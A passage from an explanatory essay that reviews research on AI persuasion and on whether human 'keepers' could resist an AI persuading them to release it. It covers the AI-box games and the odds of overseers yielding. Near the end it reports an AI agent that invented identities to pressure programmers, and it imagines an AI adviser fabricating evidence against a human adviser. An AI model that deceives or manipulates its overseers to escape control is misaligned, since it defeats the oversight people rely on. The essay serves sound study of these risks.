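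(7.48 − 6.98) − (5.58 − 5.55) = 0.47

(7.48 − 6.81) − (5.58 − 5.38) = 0.47

The drop in leniency ratings that people could attribute to the chatbot lasted two weeks but did not grow. The further rise in strictness was too small to distinguish from chance.

Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the direction extreme answers tend to move anyway when people repeat a questionnaire. The neutral scenarios had ratings near the middle of the scale, so they would not reveal this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out.

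They also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but the evidence for this is indirect. Participants gave the two chatbots similar ratings for how likeable and convincing they were. Someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it as much as one that chats about something else. Asking participants a direct question, such as what they thought the chatbot was trying to do, would have been more informative. The autocomplete experiments did ask people about influence, so they are better evidence that people can miss it.

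### Advice that people knew was tailored to them

Noticing an influence does not always stop it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI system, and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that were about equally good, so no ranking was correct. They also decided in advance which of the six possible rankings the system would recommend to each person, regardless of that person's first ranking.

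For half of the participants, the system adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic details and values, while keeping the recommendation and underlying evidence the same. Without this tailoring, 42 of 120 people (35.0%) changed their ranking; with it, 71 of 120 (59.2%) did. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the recommended ranking. Separately, the system matched its manner of speaking to some participants' personalities. People noticed the matching, but it did not reliably change their choices.

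Participants recognised that the system had tailored its arguments and reported feeling more influenced. They did not rate its advice as more correct or the system as more trustworthy. A person could notice the tailoring and still end up with a different ranking from the one they started with.

That is not necessarily a failure of resistance. Someone who cares most about avoiding losses has a good reason to pay attention when an adviser points out which company is riskier, and participants may have accepted the tailoring because it was useful. They also lost nothing by moving to an equally defensible ranking. The averages don't show whether the people who felt most influenced moved the most. If they did, asking people afterwards how much an AI system influenced them would be more useful than the autocomplete study suggests.

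### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Other researchers have found that people resist better when they know a chatbot's purpose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared such a notice with a more detailed one (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

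In one experiment, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The policies came from a list of 60 on which earlier research had found that people were strongly persuaded. All three groups used the same chatbot. One group received no notice. A second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an instruction to conceal its goal.

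Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, by 13.1 points with the label, and by only 6.3 points among people who had also read the instructions. The label was easy to see, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. It had no effect on persuasion, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, 98–99% said they had been.

People who knew the chatbot's purpose argued against it more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice. Some may have reported less change because they did not want to look gullible. Still, about half of the change remained among people who had read the chatbot's instructions only minutes earlier.

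A much vaguer warning can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot about a political topic, some participants read that language models can have motives other than giving accurate information, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group also learned which position the chatbot would take, but this made no clear difference.

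Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). This figure averages the percentage reductions for different topics and styles of argument. On a 100-point scale, the average reduction was 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among people without a warning. The two methods weight the individual results differently, so "about half" is less certain than the narrow interval implies. However, the chatbots nearly always argued against people's first answers, and if some of those answers would have moved towards the middle without any argument, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than either figure indicates.

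*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) taught people how language models work by having them play the part of one. In a roughly 15-minute exercise, participants predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers, and chose the responses that would earn the highest reward. These tasks correspond to the main stages of training a model. Participants also learned how models pick up stereotypes and produce persuasive messages. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

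Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them without a good cause, or recommended a hotel. Those who had done the exercise had 42% lower odds of giving money or choosing the promoted hotel. If a chatbot persuaded half of an untrained group, it would persuade about 37% of a trained one. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = .045), and participants knew they would not lose real money.

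The exercise raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but these ratings did not predict who resisted. Participants' earlier reports of their experience and expertise with AI also showed no clear relationship with resistance. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that self-rated expertise in a subject gave no reliable protection. Self-ratings on a questionnaire are therefore not enough to show that someone's knowledge of these systems protects them.

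It is also unclear how well these measures help people tell good arguments from bad ones. The role-playing exercise lowered the success rates of both the charity chatbot and the one soliciting money for no good reason, although Fan and colleagues found hints of better judgement. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions by presenting the consensus among academic economists, with instructions not to invent evidence. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, which suggests that the suspicion that protects people from manipulation can also keep them from correcting their mistakes.

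### Why a warning can work in one setting and fail in another

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected warnings to help too. In their second experiment, they told some writers about the tool's bias before the writing task and others right after it. Neither message significantly reduced the shift in attitudes. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said they had told people to be careful and "nothing helped".

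The wording of the warnings may be part of the reason. According to a passage from the study quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, the warnings drew on those in real AI applications. One resembled ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes, Science News reports. A reader who expects mistakes will look for false statements, but a slanted suggestion need not contain any. One suggestion in the study was that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and a reader cannot disprove that argument by looking it up. Orchinik and Rand's warning covered motives and selective evidence as well as mistakes. But Naaman says that his team also told people the AI was biased, so the wording probably does not explain everything.

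The task probably matters more. In a conversation, a person can see that the claims are the chatbot's and, having read a warning, can answer them one by one. Someone writing an essay with an AI tool is concentrating on the next sentence, and the tool's contribution soon becomes part of the writer's own argument, which a warning to distrust the AI's words does not cover.

Writers also have to know which way the tool is pushing them, because, as Wilson and Brekke pointed out, people cannot correct a judgement properly without knowing the direction of the influence. A chatbot that argues for a policy reveals its position within a few lines, which may be why the people whom Orchinik and Rand told about that position in advance did no better than those who received the general warning. Most users of the autocomplete tool, however, thought its suggestions were balanced. If they read that the tool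 is biased, they still do not know whether to become more or less favourable to standardised tests.

The third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* supports the idea that a warning is harder to apply during a task. Participants classified items with the help of an AI system that made systematic errors. A general warning did not stop them from following the system's wrong suggestions, but it made them less likely to repeat its errors later, when they worked alone. In the two earlier experiments, however, warnings did help people during the task.

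Chance could also have hidden a benefit of the warnings in the autocomplete study. Halving a half-point effect would have made a difference of a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, which may be too small to detect with 1,097 participants divided among several groups and four topics. Orchinik and Rand's second experiment was slightly larger, and the effect of the general warning alone still narrowly missed significance. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the messages had not "made any dent", which suggests the measured difference was close to zero. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the same warning to people who write with a slanted tool and to people who talk with a slanted chatbot.

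### Contests between AI systems and expert persuaders

How much protection people need also depends on who is trying to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not learn whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

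The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. After losing to the AI systems, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, studied their earlier conversations, and saw what it would have written in their place. The best performers in most of these groups could win up to £1,000.

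| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader matched the AI systems in the first two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems.

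The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, this number predicted persuasion very closely, whether or not the claims were true. A person who has to deal with a persuasive AI system could therefore benefit from demanding short messages and taking time over each one.

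Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The Japanese fraud victims who had trusted themselves to recognise a lie were relying on a similar ability, although they, unlike the participants, could compare the caller's voice with one they knew.

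In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### What a record of resisting people is worth

Some people are confident because they have sat through sales pitches, debates and family arguments without giving in. This is better evidence than a bare claim of resistance because it concerns what they did. But all of those persuaders were human, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results can be used to set a rough limit on how strongly one such success suggests that a person would resist an AI system.

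Among participants who opposed a policy at first, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it. For the groups of human persuaders, the figure was between 24% and 34%. Imagine 100 opponents, and take the highest human figure, so that 66 would hold out against a person and 52 against the AI. Suppose, as generously as possible, that all 52 are among the 66. The other 14 would resist the person and then yield to the AI. The likelihood ratio for having resisted a person is then

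(52 ÷ 52) ÷ (14 ÷ 48) ≈ 3.4

which raises the chance of holding out against the AI from 52% to 79%. With the lowest human figure, the ratio can be no higher than 2, and the chance rises to 68%. If resisting people had nothing to do with resisting AI systems, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 52%. Many participants had several conversations on different issues, so the researchers' data might show where in this range the true value lies.

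A long record of resisting persuasion should count for more than one conversation, if the persuaders were skilled. Most people have rarely faced a world champion debater, let alone one who can write five times as much in a fraction of the time. The comparison may also be unfair to human persuaders, because Hackenburg and colleagues' participants met strangers through text. A friend or a trusted doctor might do better than either the debaters or the AI, so someone who has resisted pressure from people close to them may have passed a harder test than anyone in these experiments.

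A keeper would also know the AI system's goal. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, knowing the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its effect. This matters less than it seems to when judging a keeper's record, because people usually know a salesman's goal too, and that knowledge will have made it easier for them to resist persuasion in the past.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for an election months away, but less so for a keeper, who might have to be persuaded only once, for long enough to grant an AI system access.

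However, changing one's opinion of a policy is very different from abandoning a duty. The participants were not responsible for the policies they discussed, and each could give away at most £1. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI systems' effects on attitudes were unrelated to their effects on behaviour. A keeper could become convinced that an AI system deserves more freedom and still refuse to grant it because of a promise, as the people on the beach kept theirs. A keeper could also give in without being convinced. Most of the students who handed over their unlocked phones had heard no argument at all, and asking them to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 would not have predicted what they did.

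## People who say no AI could talk them into releasing it

Some people are certain that no AI could talk them into releasing it. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, presented this claim as he kept hearing it, in a short dialogue written for an online mailing list. One speaker suggests sealing an AI inside hardware that can affect the world only through a single channel to its programmers. The other expects an AI that thinks faster and better than people to talk the programmers into letting it out. The first replies, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no."

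Almost anyone is able to refuse to release an AI, but people often agree to requests they could refuse. When an experimenter asked 103 students for their unlocked phones, all of them could have said no, and three did. If someone guarding an AI says it could never talk him into releasing it, that is reassuring only as a prediction that he will refuse every time, even when the speaker is cleverer than anyone he has ever met.

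### Five games over text chat

Yudkowsky offered to test the prediction by playing the AI himself. In his game, the AI player and the keeper exchange typed messages for at least two hours, and the keeper may resolve beforehand to believe anything. The AI player wins only if the keeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The rules Yudkowsky later published forbid the AI player to trick the keeper into typing the words that release the AI, or to use bribes or threats from outside the game. Keepers may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and stepping out of character, and they make the final decision in disputes about the rules. But they must keep talking until the time is up, and they cannot ask real friends for advice. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

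Yudkowsky wrote these rules after his first two games, for which the players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum time. In March 2002 he played against Nathan Russell, who would receive $10 for keeping the AI in, and in July against David McFadzean, who would receive $20. Both let the AI out. McFadzean had known that Russell released it, but still could not imagine anything that would persuade him to do the same. Similarly, people who have heard of obedience experiments expect more obedience from others, but not from themselves.

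Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. The first of these keepers released the AI, the other two refused, and he then stopped playing.

Michael Wiik, another member of the mailing list, called the tests ridiculous because the person playing the AI could lie, even about agreeing to the rules. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that cheating would not help, since the AI wins only if the keeper personally announces the release. He wrote that the tests were meant to show that people are wrong when they say nothing could convince them against their will.

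A single release refutes a keeper's claim that no AI could persuade them. Unlike in the phone studies, the same people in the first two games made the prediction and then faced the request. But Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who could not imagine an AI persuading them. Without doubters for comparison, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from his games. He also suspected that the people who offered him thousands of dollars were curious rather than convinced of their immunity, so only the first two games clearly tested the claim.

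### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky described his results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". He was released in three of five games, a rate of 60%, but even if the five keepers had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and they were not chosen at random because they had approached him. According to LessWrong's *ai boxing containment*, Justin Corwin played another 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, and was released in many but not all of them. His success makes it harder to attribute Yudkowsky's releases to his talent or to the kind of person who sought him out.

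Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, raised a more serious doubt about how committed the keepers had really been. He would never have believed that two hours of conversation could change the minds of people who seemed so firm, and he asked what they had imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested questioning each keeper in public before the game and letting other people offer reasons for keeping the AI in. The interview would put the keeper's claim on record, but it might also make the keeper more likely to refuse, as in Sherman's experiments on prediction.

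The results at different stakes give Finney's doubt a little support. Both keepers who stood to gain $10 or $20 released the AI, while two of the three who stood to gain much more did not. One keeper who had released the AI later said that the stakes had not mattered to them, and doubted that Yudkowsky could win against anyone with a serious reason outside the game to hold out. Five games are too few to settle the question, since even if the stakes made no difference, the two games with the lowest stakes would both be among the three releases 30% of the time. A real keeper would have far more at stake than any of these players, since a man played the AI in these games.

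In another message to the list, Yudkowsky said he kept the conversations secret because he did not want readers to look through them and decide that they would not have been convinced. Many readers probably would have decided that, judging calmly and from a distance, like the students who only imagined someone asking for their phone. But secrecy also prevents critics from checking whether a keeper took the game seriously or had agreed to lose. Collusion does not easily explain why Yudkowsky later lost two games with a lot of money at stake. To address the other doubts, the players could let someone they both trust read the conversation and answer a few specific questions about it.

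Keepers have also held out against other people playing the AI. In 2013 a player called Tuxedage reported losing twice as the AI. One of these games lasted two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, with stakes of $300 to play and $750 if the AI got out. In 2024 the keeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* released the AI, but had been certain all along that a real superintelligent AI could escape, so the game didn't refute any claim of resistance.

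These reports can't show how often keepers give in, because players choose which games to write about, and a keeper who has said no for two hours may have little to tell. The keeper who won the game in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* found it uninteresting and did not provide a summary. Despite these doubts, some confident people did give in to another human, in a game where they had little to lose by doing so.

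### The case for a forewarned keeper

A keeper can object that most research on persuasion is about people in a worse position. The students with the phones had no warning, whereas a keeper knows what the AI wants and has one rule to follow. The keeper does not have to win the argument and, outside a game, can end the conversation or ask a colleague. Some players find this argument overwhelming. One person who commented on the 'frustrating' game had never lost as a keeper and never expected to. Another planned to spend two boring hours answering every offer with the same refusal.

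Forewarning helps, but it only halved the chatbot's effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Yudkowsky's first two keepers released the AI even though they knew what he wanted.

A warning also does little for people who do not notice that they are being asked for something. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, written in early 2026, a researcher argues that people go wrong by picturing a persuasive AI as a salesman. The researcher has run exercises based on the *AI 2027* forecast, asking participants to decide how persuasive very powerful AI systems would be, and thinks most of them set the level too low. In the post's example, a politician has an AI adviser that is nearly always right. Over a month, the AI supplies evidence that a trusted human adviser is disloyal, and the politician has no particular reason to doubt this more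 than the AI's other advice. The example is invented and assumes an extremely capable AI, but it describes a situation in which someone determined to say no would not notice anything to refuse.

People may also become keepers without knowing it. Rzeczpospolita's *„Nikt nie wie, co się wydarzy”* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an AI agent invented identities to pressure the programmers in charge of a software project. One reviewer rejected the agent's suspicious changes. The reviewer was refusing a real AI system, and presumably needed no special resolve, only the habit of checking what strangers submit.

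A single rule gives keepers a clearer advantage over the people in most experiments, because they do not have to judge each request on its merits. A simple promise worked well for the people on the beach, who could see the thief taking the radio, but it can be much less obvious what counts as releasing an AI. The keeper in the 'frustrating' game won by never saying the words of release. By the end, though, the imaginary AI had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to live video from people's phones, and its nanobots were in the atmosphere. Yudkowsky's rules do not count any of this as a release, but a real keeper who allowed it would have failed.

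Always saying no also conflicts with the reason for having a keeper. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the programmers mean to keep the AI sealed until they are convinced it is safe, so they have to be open to some reasons for releasing it. An unsafe AI would try to give them those reasons. Someone who would refuse whatever the AI said could truthfully claim to be immune, but the programmers could get the same result by not giving anyone the key.

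Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, said in August 2026 that people would not keep control of much smarter AI systems simply by outthinking them (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). A keeper can accept this and reply that saying no requires no thinking, and a keeper who has run out of answers can indeed still refuse. But people also comply without hearing any argument, as most of the students with the phones did.

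The clearest advantage real keepers have over players is that they are free to stop. If a player asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed and carry on. A third commenter on the same game said that, with a real AI, they would often want to think overnight and consult other people. This would probably help, since AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters when they had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. However, people tend not to use this freedom when they need it most, and most of the fraud victims in Nagano consulted nobody because they believed the caller. A compulsory delay and a second signature would protect even a keeper who no longer thought they were necessary.

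Several keepers are safer than one only to the extent that they do not all make the same mistake. In 2002 Anders Sandberg suggested playing the game with a committee of keepers, in a message to which Yudkowsky replied. Suppose that each of three keepers has a 10% chance of giving in and that the AI needs the consent of all three. If they give in independently of one another, the chance of a release is

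0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If whatever persuades one of them would persuade them all, it is still 10%.

### Choosing keepers by what they say or what they do

An organisation choosing someone to guard an AI could ask candidates whether the AI could persuade them to release it, or it could have someone try to persuade them in a practice conversation. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 candidates would resist the real AI and 700 would yield. When asked, 90% of the 300 and 80% of the 700 say they would resist. In the practice conversation, 95% of the 300 and 40% of the 700 hold out.

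| Candidates who | Would resist | Would yield | Share who would resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim they would resist | 270 | 560 | 32.5% |
| Make no such claim | 30 | 140 | 17.6% |
| Pass the test | 285 | 280 | 50.4% |
| Fail the test | 15 | 420 | 3.4% |

A candidate's claim that no AI could talk them into releasing it raises the chance that they would resist from 30% to only 32.5%, because people who would yield make the claim almost as often as people who would resist. Passing the test alone raises the chance to about 50%. Passing and making the claim would together raise it to 53%, if people who make the claim are no more likely to pass than others in the same group, whether that group would resist or yield.

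Even a keeper chosen from those who pass the test is about as likely to yield as to resist. Most of the candidates would yield to the real AI, and although only 40% of those people pass, they are nearly as numerous as the resisters who pass. The test is far better at identifying people who should not have the job. Anyone who fails has only a 3.4% chance of being able to resist the real AI, and choosing only from those who pass rules out 420 of the 700 people who would yield.

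These results depend on how closely the practice conversation resembles the real one. If a weaker persuader conducts it, more of the people who would yield to the real AI will pass. Suppose that 80% of them do instead of 40%. The chance that a candidate who passes would resist is then

285 ÷ (285 + 560) ≈ 34%

which makes the test hardly more useful than asking. A human player is probably too weak already, given that AI systems out-persuaded even elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Practising with a current AI system would be a harder test, but the keeper might later have to face a better one. Passing could also make a keeper too sure of themselves, just as people who think they have resisted a strong message become more certain of their views.

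In a CNBC interview quoted in *Thoughts on Hinton*, Hinton said that an AI more intelligent than people would be much better than any person at persuading them, and that persuasion would be enough if the AI was not in control. His 2025 TIME essay, *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, includes the summary that experts expect AI to become much smarter than people at almost everything, including persuasion, within the next 20 years. If these forecasts are right, no organisation could test its keepers in advance against a persuader as good as the one they would eventually meet. But the forecasts don't measure how trained overseers respond to AI systems, and a better persuader would still need a keeper who was free to grant what it asked.

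### Why "never" is such a strong claim

Keepers who say they would never release an AI are predicting how every conversation they have with it will end. Hinton said at the conference Egan covered that a defender has to succeed every time, because an attacker has to succeed only once. He was talking about cyberattacks, but a keeper also has to succeed every time if nobody can undo a release.

Suppose that a keeper has a 0.1% chance of yielding in any one conversation. This is an excellent record by the standards of any experiment on compliance. The chance of holding out is 0.999 in one conversation and 0.999 × 0.999 in two, so the chance of yielding at least once in 1,000 conversations is

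1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. A keeper who had 20 conversations a day would reach that number in 50 days. To keep the total risk over 1,000 conversations down to 1%, the chance of yielding in each would have to be about one in 100,000.

The calculation assumes that the keeper has the same small chance of yielding in each conversation, whatever happened in earlier ones. Later conversations would be riskier if the AI system learned from each refusal, or if the keeper grew tired or became fond of it, and safer if refusing became a habit.

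The assumption also fails if keepers differ. Suppose one keeper in 1,000 would yield in the first conversation and the other 999 would never yield. An organisation that picks a keeper at random again faces a 0.1% risk in the first conversation, but the total risk after 1,000 conversations is still 0.1%. Real keepers probably fall between these two cases, because some people are harder to persuade than others, but even the most resistant are easier to persuade on some days.

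Keepers cannot easily find out which case describes them. A keeper with a 26% chance of yielding in each game would win ten games in a row about one time in 20, so ten wins do not rule out a risk that high. To rule out a risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence, a keeper would have to win about 3,000 games in a row against persuaders as good as the AI they would guard.
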